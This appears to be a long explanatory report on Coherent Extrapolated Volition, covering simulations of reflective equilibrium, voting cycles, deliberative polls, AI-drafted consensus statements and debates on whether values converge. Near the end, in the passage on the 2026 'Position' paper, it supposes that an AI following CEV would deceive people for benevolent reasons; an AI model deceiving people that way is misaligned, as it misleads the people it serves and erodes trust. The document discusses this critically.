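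Baumgaertner and Lassiter agree that individual equilibrium doesn't guarantee shared equilibrium. They think even people who start with the same views can diverge, because they repeatedly have to choose how to resolve a conflict as they apply the method.

They tested this with a computer model in which a case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central example and a limit on how many features another case can change and still count. Their model uses strings of letters, but lies are an easier example. Suppose the four features are whether a lie is kind, small, harmless, and told to someone who has agreed to the possibility of being lied to. Your central example of an acceptable lie is praising a friend's bad haircut, which is kind, small and harmless, though your friend hasn't agreed to that possibility. You also accept any lie that differs from this one in a single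 feature.

Now you consider bluffing at cards. A bluff is small and harmless, and the other players have agreed to it, but it isn't kind. It differs from the haircut lie in two features, so your principle rejects it, though it seems fine to you. You can fix this by changing one feature of your central example, making it either a kind, small, harmless lie that the listener has agreed to or an unkind, small, harmless lie that the listener hasn't agreed to. Both new principles accept the haircut lie and the bluff, but they differ on 6 of the 16 possible kinds of lie, including the pointless fib to a stranger, which only the principle with the unkind example accepts.

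### Ten simulated reasoners

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran their model with communities of ten simulated people who never talked to one another. Each person sorted cases into acceptable and unacceptable, and had to decide what to do whenever an intuition conflicted with their principle. Everyone was guaranteed to reach equilibrium eventually, because nobody reopened a settled case and anyone who postponed a case had to classify it the next time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter wanted to know how many different equilibria the ten people would reach.

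When people started with different principles, the average was close to ten, so almost nobody agreed. Starting with the same principle reduced disagreement, but people with more intuitions still diverged more, because they had more conflicts to resolve and so more choices to make. People who usually adjusted how strictly they applied a principle diverged less than people who usually changed the central example.

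The communities did well only when their members also shared the order in which they considered cases, the number of intuitions they had, their usual way of resolving conflicts, and their view of which features mattered most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter thought it very unlikely that real people would share all of these. Giving everyone intuitions that depended on the same key feature also helped, but only if each person had few intuitions.

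This is a strict test of agreement, since two people count as disagreeing even if their principles differ about only one rare kind of case. With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, excluding those that accept or reject everything, so two people choosing at random would match less than 1% of the time. An AI looking for coherence would need people to agree only about whatever it was deciding, not to share a complete moral theory.

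### Fewer positions, but no settled questions

Simulations with a different model show more agreement. In this model, which Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published in 2021, a person starts with commitments to some sentences and looks for a theory to account for them. The person can see all the sentences and the arguments connecting them from the start. The program scores each combination of theory and commitments on how well the theory fits the commitments, how much it explains and how few principles it uses to do so, and how close the commitments stay to the original ones. It then adjusts the theory and the commitments in turn until it can't improve the score.

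In a version of the trolley problem, a person first believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that a bystander must not push a man in front of it. The theory that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone explains the first and third beliefs but contradicts the second. The program selects this theory and drops the second belief when the weights are 0.55 for how well the theory and beliefs match, 0.35 for the theory's power and simplicity, and only 0.10 for staying close to the original beliefs.

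The larger simulations used sentences without content. They covered 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two random starting positions for each set. About half of the 26,000 starting positions (13,621) led to a full equilibrium, meaning that the result had the best possible score and the theory accounted for exactly the person's commitments. Of these, 10,440 led to only one full equilibrium. In 2,444 pairs, both starting positions led to only one, and in 648 of those pairs (about 27%) it was the same one.

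People could also end up with different commitments that didn't contradict each other. The share of pairs with compatible commitments rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Reflection made 27% of the initially incompatible pairs compatible, but it also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

This improvement somewhat overstates how much people's views converged. A starting position could contradict itself, which made it incompatible with every other position, so making each person consistent would raise the number of compatible pairs even if it did not bring their views closer together. Two people could also count as compatible because one had no view on something the other cared about. A more detailed measure, which compared the two people's positions sentence by sentence, rose only slightly.

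Another set of simulations used 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible starting position. Typically, about 870 starting positions led to only 22 distinct full equilibria, leaving far fewer positions to reconcile. Yet in all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so reflection didn't settle any question for everyone.

Real people don't start from every possible position, and hardly anyone starts out in favour of poisoned pizza. If everyone starts on the same side of a question and no argument gives them a reason to change their minds, they can continue to agree. Reflection seems more likely to preserve such agreement than to produce it between people who start far apart.

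### Consistent people with terrible values

A person can also pass every test of consistency and still want something awful. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses characters she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, who are perfectly consistent in this report's terms. One, from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He isn't mistaken about what suffering is like, he has no secret wish to be kinder, and none of his other values conflict with torture, so the methods that work on Fred have nothing to correct.

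Another example, from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, though, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Yudkowsky's procedure takes account of predictable regret. It might therefore help this man, who will regret his choice every Tuesday, but it wouldn't help with Caligula, who regrets nothing.

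Street believes that what people have reason to do depends on their own values, so she accepts that Caligula would have reason to torture people. She thinks this is easier to accept once we realise how unlike us he would have to be, and that the rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

Moral realists such as Parfit reply that Caligula is consistent but wrong, because other people's suffering gives him a reason to stop whether he cares about it or not. Even if this is true, it may not change his extrapolated volition. An AI could add this moral truth to what he knows, and he might believe it and carry on, just as Fred might accept the truth about the climate and still vote with his friends.

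Other philosophers deny that Caligula could be consistent. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anybody who values anything must value their own humanity, and that this commits them to valuing everyone else's. If she is right, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he tortures someone, and making his preferences consistent would make him stop. Michael Smith's view that fully rational people would eventually agree has a similar implication. Street rejects this approach because she doesn't think any particular moral values follow just from valuing something. This matters for CEV because if consistency requires some morality, making people consistent should bring them closer together. If it doesn't, a consistent Caligula and his victims have an unresolvable disagreement.

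Caligula is an imaginary example, so he doesn't show that many people are like him. Cruel people may usually be more like Fred, with mixed motives and excuses they would give up if they understood themselves better. But that would be a fortunate fact about people, and an AI would have to check whether it's true.

### The order of the arguments

Critics of CEV also argue that what someone would want after hearing all the arguments may depend on the order in which they hear them. Suppose Mia hasn't yet thought about trolley problems, and that she will keep the first verdict she reaches and make later ones fit it. If she first considers diverting the trolley, she decides that she should. When she then considers pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, she sees no difference and decides to push him. If she considers the bridge case first, she refuses to push the man and then refuses to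 divert the trolley.

Similarly, the cases that simulated people in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model had already settled limited how they could change their principles later, and they diverged more when they considered cases in different orders. If real people are like this, whoever chooses the order of the arguments may also determine the conclusion. Asking Mia which order she would prefer might not help, since her answer could depend on what she has already heard.

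Yudkowsky's framework treats this as spread. The AI could simulate Mia hearing the arguments in a thousand different orders. If she pushes the man in 500 simulations and refuses in the other 500, the AI shouldn't claim to know what she wants. Yudkowsky says that when muddle and spread make the result too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. If Mia refuses to poison anyone's pizza in all thousand simulations, the AI can still act on that.

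Some defenders of CEV add that several different endpoints might all be good, so which one people reach may not matter much. That is plausible if the endpoints differ in how to spend a pleasant future, but not if they differ on whether to push the man.

How much the order matters also depends on how the extrapolated person thinks. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people met cases one at a time, as people usually do. In the Beisbart model, people could see every argument at once, and the order mattered only when two adjustments scored equally well. About three quarters of the starting positions that reached a full equilibrium led to only one such equilibrium. An AI could reduce the spread in Mia's volition by imagining a Mia who can weigh every argument together, but no human can do that, so this would also move her extrapolated volition further from the Mia who exists now.

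## Reflecting together

An AI could correct Mia's facts and sort out her principles without modelling Noah, but Yudkowsky wanted it to model the two of them in contact with each other. He added "had grown up farther together" to his definition because he didn't want the AI to extrapolate who you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell".

People influence one another, so an extrapolation that ignored those influences, whatever they turn out to be, would describe people who will never exist. Yudkowsky's hope that the influences would make people nicer is less well founded, since company can make people crueller as well as kinder. He allows for this by letting the extrapolation skip influences that people would judge not worth including, such as the most appealing possible trash-talk TV show. That is a little circular, because people's judgment of the show may depend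 on how much of it they have watched.

He thought social interaction was probably impossible to predict exactly, but no harder to predict than a single person's volition. Where the AI can't tell how a conversation would go, that uncertainty counts as spread.

Talking can change what people believe, as it did for Gina and Hugh. It can also change what they value. For example, someone who moves in next door to people he used to despise may come to care what happens to them. Talking can also change people's understanding of what they are arguing about, which can make a dispute much easier to settle even if everyone still wants what they wanted before.

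### Three neighbours and a garden

Rosa, Sam and Tom share a garden and have to decide whether to pave none (A), half (B) or all (C) of it for parking.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | A | B | C |
| Sam | B | C | A |
| Tom | C | A | B |

Rosa likes the garden as it is. Sam wants somewhere to park and somewhere to sit, but he would give up the grass before the parking. Tom wants a full car park and thinks half of one would be the worst option, because it would ruin the lawn without leaving room to turn a car.

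They vote on two options at a time. Rosa and Tom prefer A to B, so A wins 2 to 1. Rosa and Sam prefer B to C, so B wins 2 to 1. Sam and Tom prefer C to A, so C wins 2 to 1. The majority's preferences go in a circle like the pizza eater's, although each neighbour's own preferences are consistent. Political scientists call this Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

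List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) explain in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* why this is a problem for majority voting. No result is stable, because a majority would always rather have something else. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the neighbours first vote between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with A and C, C wins and then loses to B.

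Now suppose Sam shows Tom that half the garden would hold two cars with room to turn. Tom still wants C most, but he now puts B second and A last. B beats A 2 to 1, because Sam and Tom prefer it, and beats C 2 to 1, because Rosa and Sam prefer it. The circle is gone, and B wins in whatever order they vote. The neighbours still have the same three favourites they started with, but they now have a way to resolve their disagreement.

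With Tom's new ranking, all three neighbours' preferences fit one line running from A through B to C. Each neighbour has a favourite point on the line and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked* because a graph of how much each person likes each option along the line has just one peak. Tom's old graph would have been high at both ends with a dip in the middle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences never produce a circle. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the person in the middle of the line beats or ties with every other option.

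Tom only had to see the choice as Rosa and Sam did, as a question of how much to pave. He could still disagree with them about what to do. List and colleagues call this shared understanding *meta-agreement*. In their example, people discussing electricity realise that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Somebody who cares most about the environment may then rank them wind, gas, coal, and somebody who cares most about bills may rank them in the reverse order, but both see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness.

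This is still some way from coherence, which Yudkowsky says is not a simple majority vote. Rosa might hate losing half the garden far more than Tom would mind losing half the car park, but their rankings don't show how strongly each of them feels. If she couldn't bear that loss, a 2 to 1 vote for B would settle the matter only by overruling her.

### Nine polls and thirteen issues

List and colleagues tested whether discussion lines up people's preferences in this way, using data from nine *deliberative polls*. The organisers of a deliberative poll interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning panels of experts and policy makers. The small groups have moderators who try not to steer the discussion. At the end, the participants answer the interview questions again.

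The participants ranked between three and five options on each of thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, whether Australia should become a republic, and how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property taxes. A few hundred people rarely have perfectly single-peaked preferences, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of each group whose rankings all fitted one line. For the three neighbours, this share was two thirds before Tom changed his mind and 100% afterwards.

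The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 12 on three that had received a moderate amount, but fell by about half a point on the three that people had already argued about a lot. The biggest rise was on tax sharing in New Haven, from 52% to 80% of 132 people. The options there ran naturally from no sharing to compulsory sharing, which may have made the line easier to see. In Australia the share fell from 83% to 78%.

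Agreement about first choices increased on only four of the thirteen issues. In a poll for the Texas electricity company SWEPCO, 103 people initially favoured building wind or solar plants and 25 favoured saving energy. After the weekend, 65 favoured wind or solar and 115 favoured saving energy. Their first choices were more evenly divided than before, but the share of rankings that fitted one line had risen from about 41% to 56%.

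Only 149 of the 232 people in the SWEPCO poll had named a single favourite before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards. Someone without a single favourite can't have single-peaked preferences, so part of the rise may come from people forming a view for the first time. Forming a view is useful, but it's different from people with clashing views coming to see the options along a common line. This effect explains much less of the rise in New Haven, where 120 of the 132 participants had a favourite from the start.

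The discussions themselves seem to have caused much of the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed tax sharing first and the other half discussed the airport first. In each half, most or all of the alignment in rankings on tax sharing happened during the period that included that half's discussion of it.

What people learned may matter too. On the issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who ended the weekend better informed and by 5 among the less informed. On the three most familiar issues, it fell by 11 points among the less informed. This makes it less likely that participants were just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. It isn't proof, because people who finish a weekend well informed may differ from the others in many ways.

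### How talking can create a circle

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to study when discussion removes circles and when it creates them. Members of a simulated group take turns announcing their rankings of three options. After each announcement, everyone else can move to a ranking between their own and the one announced.

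How far they move depends on how much weight they give their own rankings. Suppose Rosa ranks the options A, B, C and hears somebody announce B, A, C. If she gives both rankings equal weight, she moves halfway and treats A and B as tied. If she gives her own ranking more than three quarters of the weight, she keeps it unchanged.

Discussion tended to bring the simulated groups closer to *single-plateaued* preferences, a looser version of single-peaked ones that allows ties. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to create irrational group preferences instead of removing them. These results didn't depend on whether the group reached meta-agreement.

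The garden example shows how a small concession can do this. Tom now ranks the options C, B, A. Suppose Rosa persuades him only that an untouched garden is better than a half-paved one. His ranking becomes C, A, B, and the circle returns, even though he agrees with Rosa more than before. If she had persuaded him completely, A would have had two of the three votes and there would have been no circle. So discussion that changes people's minds only a little may leave the group worse off than no discussion.

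Whom people listen to also matters. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), simulated people adjust their rankings to fit in with others whose rankings are already similar. When they listened only to people with views very close to their own, circles were as common as if nobody had talked. When they listened more widely, circles became much rarer, especially if there were many options. An AI that extrapolated people only among their friends would lose this benefit.

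The order in which people speak can matter as much as who takes part. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy adapted the 2021 model to groups of 3 to 99 people and checked whose original ranking ended up closest to the group's final one. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's ranking was at least as close as anyone else's in 35–37% of simulations, compared with about 8% for an ordinary member who spoke later. In all but very small groups, speaking first was a bigger advantage than being the most influential member.

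In this model, each person moves a little towards every speaker, so by the time the last one speaks, the others have already moved towards the first. This happens even though nobody reasons badly or misunderstands what they hear. Rafiee Rad and colleagues also found that groups tended to gain more structure when the first speaker had more effect on the outcome. Some of the improvement in the simulations may therefore come from people moving towards whichever opinion came first. An AI could guard against this by simulating the conversation in many different orders, as it could with Mia's arguments.

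These models leave out a lot of what people do when they talk. Sahrani (2025) points out in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* that Rafiee Rad and Roy's simulated people announce rankings but never give reasons, so they can't come to a shared understanding of the problem. Sam changed Tom's mind by telling him how many cars would fit, but in the 2021 model Sam could only have repeated that he preferred B.

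Sahrani built a model in which people also exchange beliefs about where political candidates stand on each issue, and calibrated it with data from America in One Room, a deliberative experiment with US voters. Adding meta-agreement reduced circles and brought preferences closer to single-peaked. In the same model, a rule that gave people influence according to what Sahrani calls their ego matched real opinion changes better than a rule based on their knowledge, so well-informed people weren't necessarily persuasive. If that's true of real conversations, an AI that predicted them accurately would also reproduce the influence of people who are confident and wrong. To avoid this, it would have to correct everyone's facts first or let people decide in advance how much confidence should count.

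### Groups that move towards an extreme

Discussion can also push a whole group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call *group polarization*. Suppose the neighbours on one street rate a paving plan at 7 out of 10 on average before a meeting and at 9 afterwards. The group has polarized, although its members may now agree more closely. If the neighbours on another street met and went from 3 to 1, the two groups would be further apart than if neither had met.

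Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, looked for this effect in deliberative polls. They compared people's opinions with their "full-consideration" attitudes, which they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. These attitudes are close to an extrapolated volition, though they leave out the wish to be a better person. Discussion might move people away from them by polarizing a group, making its members too alike, or pulling everyone towards the opinions of the socially advantaged.

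Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, from 21 deliberative polls, and found no routine or strong tendency towards any of the three. Members of a group became very slightly more alike, and the groups' average opinions became very slightly more moderate.

These results are reassuring about well-run discussions, but the organisers of these polls assign people to groups at random, brief them on both sides and train moderators to stop anyone dominating. Outside such events, people mostly choose whom they talk to. The results suggest that polarization is avoidable, and they give an AI a reason to model people reflecting in mixed groups when it extrapolates their preferences. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the AI modelled people growing up among companions they would choose themselves.

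Agreement also doesn't always mean that a discussion has gone well. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement* describes a model with two subgroups whose interests are directly opposed. With full information, each subgroup would prefer a different option, and a third option would be everyone's second choice. The simulated people exchange arguments and gradually form a view of which option is best for them. If they all come to favour the same option, at least one subgroup must be mistaken about its own interests.

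In that model, people's style of arguing affects whether they reach consensus. "Advocates" argue for whatever seems best for themselves. "Diplomats" do too, unless the person they are talking to seems to benefit least from it. Then they argue for a second-best option. When people start with an accurate idea of their own interests, diplomats are more likely to reach consensus. But a consensus that diplomacy produces by confusing people about what they want wouldn't survive extrapolation. Once an AI told them the facts, they would disagree again, as Ann and Cal did. They could still choose the middle option as a compromise, knowing that it was nobody's favourite.

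### Statements written by an AI

Most people will never take part in a deliberative poll, and some researchers hope AI can make such discussions cheaper and larger. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose using such technology to guide institutions and powerful AI systems by the "will of humanity". They define this as everyone's considered preferences about possible futures, whether or not those preferences agree. Unlike Yudkowsky, they work with preferences that present-day people would act on, so those people should recognise the result as their own much more easily. They deliberately don't specify how to combine the preferences into a decision.

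*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes an early experiment. Members of small groups each wrote down their opinion on a social or political question. An AI drafted statements intended to express the group's common ground, and chose one by predicting how each member would rank them. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the AI revised it.

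The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to ones written by human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. People often moved towards a shared position afterwards. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. The findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the UK.

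A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, but even matching a human mediator would be useful if the AI could serve thousands of groups at once. It is harder to tell what endorsing a shared statement commits people to. Rosa, Sam and Tom might all endorse a statement that parking and green space both matter and still be unable to choose between A, B and C. The statement could help, though, if it led them to see the dispute as a question of how much to pave. The participants dealt with the AI rather than directly with one another, so the experiment is better evidence about finding common ground between existing opinions than about how people change when they talk with each other.

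### A weekend and fifty years

Participants in a deliberative poll spend a weekend together, far less than the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky imagines. That is long enough for Tom to learn how many cars fit in half a garden, but probably too short for him to become fond of Rosa, or to start caring about the garden because she does. Participants also go home to the same friends and jobs, so any loyalty that stopped them from accepting an unwelcome fact before the weekend is still there afterwards.

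More time together wouldn't necessarily bring preferences further into line. List and colleagues expected the benefits of discussion to diminish, and preferences on the most familiar issues lined up no better after the weekend than before it. People may already have gained most of the benefits of this kind of discussion from years of public argument. But among the better-informed participants, the share whose preferences fitted one line still rose by about 8 points on those issues, so there were still benefits to learning more. If fifty years together had a much larger effect, it would probably be because people came to care about different things, which these experiments barely test.

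People also hear from their parents and teachers years before they hear from anyone else. Organisers of a deliberative poll can mix the groups and make sure that everyone is heard, but the AI would be extrapolating adults whom parents and teachers have already influenced. Simulating later conversations in a different order wouldn't undo that influence.

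## Whether longer reflection brings values together

Nobody has observed people reflecting together for fifty years under conditions close to those Yudkowsky imagines, so claims about how their values would change rest mainly on argument. Optimists think people who reflect well will end up wanting the same things, so an AI would find more coherence the farther it extrapolated. Pessimists suspect that people's values seem alike now only because nobody has reflected for very long.

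### What fully rational people would want

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, the philosopher Michael Smith claimed that all fully rational people would have the same desires about what to do. Hubin's *Converging on values* describes the puzzle behind this claim. We tend to think that moral statements are objective and motivate people. But if motivation comes from desires, and desires differ from person to person, it's hard to see how one moral fact could give everyone a reason to act.

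Smith started from what you would want if your desires could survive any reasoned criticism. You would have no false beliefs, know all the relevant facts, imagine each option vividly, and have a consistent and unified set of desires. Two people might meet all these conditions and still want different things, so Smith added that a desire gives you a reason only if everyone who met them would share it. Otherwise your reasons would depend on what you happened to like, which he thought too arbitrary to justify anything.

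The tests resemble Yudkowsky's "knew more" and "thought faster", but Smith needed far more agreement than CEV does. If every human being cared only about filling the world with pleasure, an AI looking for coherence would find it everywhere. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, uses the same case as an example of agreement he would not accept, because it would be an accident and other possible beings might care about something else. He needed every possible rational being to agree, so CEV could still work even if he was wrong that they would.

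Even if Smith is right, CEV could still fail. Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith counts people as sharing a desire when each wants the same kind of thing for themselves. If Rosa and Sam each want the bigger slice of cake, their desires have converged in Smith's sense, but they still conflict over who gets it. The same is true of the two Dennises who each want to own the world.

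Smith didn't expect reflection to give everyone the same tastes. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit a bar that serves good wine. Sobel uses a distinction from Allan Gibbard to show that this approach doesn't work for every preference. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so spinach is a matter of taste. He opposes cruelty even in situations where he would want to be cruel, so his opposition to cruelty is an ideal. Smith's view requires rational people to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and to share all their ideals.

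Differences in taste cause little trouble for coherence, because people can order different drinks. Disagreements about whether something is a matter of taste cause more. If a vegetarian holds the ideal that nobody should eat pepperoni, and her friend treats it as a matter of taste, ordering two pizzas doesn't resolve their disagreement because she still objects to her friend eating it.

### Whether the claim survives its critics

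Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped to end disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's. Sobel replies that much of this argument succeeded through false facts and bad logic, often in front of audiences who were in no position to object or who already shared the speakers' upbringing and moral vocabulary. Sobel thinks Smith needs to provide a series of better precedents, in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of accurate facts and good reasoning.

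*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* defends Gilbert Harman's objection about a successful criminal who sees no reason to avoid harming people outside his own organisation. Because Smith requires unanimity, he has to conclude that there are no moral facts if even one such criminal is fully rational. CEV is less vulnerable to this objection, since a few criminals needn't prevent strong agreement among everyone else.

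In 2024 Smith himself called his attempt to vindicate morality through convergence "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each reach reflective equilibrium after considering and rejecting the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To say that one of them reasoned badly, Smith would need to know whose premises deserve belief. He can't appeal to moral truth, because he was using convergence to show that moral truth exists. This is a version of Kelly and McGrath's objection to reflective equilibrium, and Smith accepts it.

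Smith now starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. A good parasite, for example, is one that succeeds in living off its host. Smith thinks that agents have such a standard too, and that it gives every reflective agent the same moral obligations. If that's right, Shinger and Shcanlon could settle their dispute without relying on the moral beliefs they already hold. But a consistent Caligula might accept that he is a poor example of an agent and carry on as before, as he might after accepting any other moral truth.

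### Parfit's prediction

Derek Parfit was cautious about convergence at first. In a 1984 passage that Sobel quotes, he wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage because a majority had only recently come to openly disbelieve in God. He thought nobody could yet predict whether people would reach agreement in ethics as they do in mathematics. Sobel notes that this undermines Smith's appeal to history. If religious authority produced much of past moral agreement, that agreement is weak evidence of what free reasoning would produce.

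In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit predicted that nearly everyone would reach similar moral beliefs in ideal conditions, where people knew the relevant facts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. As a moral realist, he believed there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. If people in ideal conditions still disagreed, it would be hard to believe they could recognise those truths. He supported his prediction by arguing that the best versions of three rival theories, Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism, agree about which acts are wrong.

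Even if longer reflection leads people to the same judgments, they may still disagree about why. Mia might refuse to push the man off the bridge because he has a right not to be pushed, while Noah might refuse because a general rule against pushing people has better results. An AI could act on their agreement about this case. But they will use their reasons to answer new questions, and they may disagree about a case where a rule that allows pushing has better results.

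Parfit's conditions also raise Smith's problem of circularity. Shinger might regard Shcanlon's intuitions about rights as a distorting influence, and Shcanlon might say the same about Shinger's indifference to them. Parfit's prediction is hard to test unless they can identify distortions without first deciding who is right.

### Convergence without moral truths

People's values might also converge even if there is no moral truth. People share a biology and many experiences, such as childhood, friendship, illness and the prospect of death, so the same arguments may change their values in similar ways. But similar starting points don't guarantee convergence, because small differences can grow as people reflect.

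Different societies also face similar problems. Suppose one society lives to build temples and another lives to breed horses. Both will do better if people keep their promises and don't steal, so both may come to value honesty. They may still fight over a valley that one wants for a temple and the other for pasture, because agreeing on honesty as a means doesn't give them the same ends.

*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, treats this limit as an advantage. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that people need these to achieve almost any set of goals. The standard would rule out deception whatever anyone wanted, whereas an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity endorsed doing so for benevolent reasons. Developers could start checking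 an AI's accuracy today, without extrapolating anyone's preferences. But the standard does not settle whether an honest and competent AI should build the temple.

### Opposed ideologies and good manners

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *CEV*, a short online post, that coherence and extrapolation are in tension. His example is a group made up of a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian (who wants the world to contain as much well-being as possible), a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies are very poor predictors of who is polite or arrogant in daily life, but much better predictors of how they vote and which charities they support. Ideology matters most for how each would redesign the universe with complete power, because reality and other people have never tempered those plans. Almost any of them would find another's paradise a hell, and might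 find their own paradise a hell too.

The question in CEV is close to that last one. Armstrong thinks the phrase "more the people we wished we were" makes matters worse, because the person you wish to be depends on your ideals, which is where people differ most. Yudkowsky hoped that growing up together would bring people closer, but Armstrong thinks this only obscures the difficulty and concludes that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes."

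He therefore suggests finding humanity's common volition first and extrapolating it afterwards. He gives no method, but an AI could start with only the wishes that people share now. Armstrong's four ideologues, for example, might all want to keep their promises, treat their neighbours decently and eat pizza that isn't poisoned. The AI could then work out what an imaginary person with only those wishes would want after learning and thinking more. It would have only one volition to extrapolate, so it would have no disagreements to resolve.

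But the disagreement could return as spread, which is uncertainty about where further thought would lead. The imaginary person wants to be kind but has no view on whether people who don't exist yet matter as much as the neighbours, because the four disagree about that. With more thought, the imaginary person might decide either way.

The result might also please none of them, since the wishes people don't share often limit the ones they do. Everyone wants less pain, but a climber also wants to climb and a nun wants to fast. An imaginary person without those wishes might decide to ban climbing and fasting. Concerns held by only a few people would also be excluded. If only a minority now objects to keeping chimpanzees in cages, the common volition would exclude that objection, even if most people would have shared it after learning more. Extrapolating each person first gives the others a chance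 to change their minds.

One commenter on Armstrong's post concluded the opposite, arguing that people have become more cooperative over history and that, if this continues, extrapolating their preferences before combining them should make agreement easier. Another commenter had already pointed out that living together quickly makes people behave alike, while their values change much more slowly. An AI that relied on this trend would need to distinguish people coming to want the same things from people only getting better at tolerating each other.

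### Modelling situations people could live in

Yudkowsky replied that extrapolation needn't involve asking anyone for a grand plan. The AI would give the modelled person its own expectations of what would happen after each possible action. For example, it would model the choices of a fundamentalist who already anticipated the same events as the AI, rather than telling a fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and modelling them screaming at it. Most choices would then be about concrete situations that the person could live in, and Armstrong agrees that ideology matters less in those. When a reader asked whether this had always been the plan, Yudkowsky said he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly at the time. He was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.

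His reply works well when people have misjudged their own utopia. The Marxist may be picturing comradeship and the libertarian freedom. If they could anticipate an ordinary day in their utopias, the Marxist might notice how long the meetings are, and the libertarian might notice that every road has a toll. Both might then settle for something closer to the world they know, which would bring their preferences closer together.

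Longer reflection does less to bring values together when people already judge an outcome correctly and like it. A devout woman might accurately picture life in a town where everyone prays together and long to live there, while her atheist neighbour pictures it just as accurately and dreads it. Living in different towns could satisfy them both, unless she also wants him to pray.

Some choices also have effects that nobody can experience directly. A total utilitarian would like many more happy people to exist, but a day in a world of a hundred billion people might feel much like a day in a world of ten billion. She and her opponents couldn't decide which world to choose by anticipating a day in each. Armstrong's objection is strongest for choices like this, which a very capable AI might have to make.

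Vivid experience can also be a bad guide. If you anticipated exactly how heroin feels, you might want it very much. A commenter in the same discussion suggests asking whether someone who had lost the desire for heroin, but had otherwise changed very little, would be glad it was gone. That test seems right for heroin, but it could give opposite answers about religion, because a believer who lost her faith and an atheist who found faith might both be glad of the change.

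Yudkowsky's reply therefore resolves many disagreements about what a society would be like to live in, but far fewer about what a society is for.

### Ten metres and a hundred miles

In *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether people's values would converge. They ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. One reason for hope is that people with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy. Another is that many moral disputes, including some about euthanasia, are really disputes about facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these reasons support only very limited convergence.

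Suppose Mia thinks a good life is a pleasant one, and Noah thinks it is one in which you get what you want. Both would cure malaria, because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal. But if they could design lives in detail, Mia might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which Noah would consider close to worthless. They would disagree more as they gained more power to pursue their own ideas of a good life.

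People also come to agree because they are pressured to. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their agreement is sincere, but federal pressure explains it better than moral reflection does. An AI extrapolating their preferences would start from that agreement, which might or might not survive once they knew its history.

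MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres must still be close to each other, but this doesn't show that they will still be close after 100 miles. If they walk in straight lines whose directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Two walkers heading for the same mountain can set off in different directions and still meet at the top. So the comparison shows that being close now is poor evidence that people will stay close, but it doesn't show that they will diverge. A moral realist would say the mountain is the moral truth, while others might say it is some tendency that all humans share.

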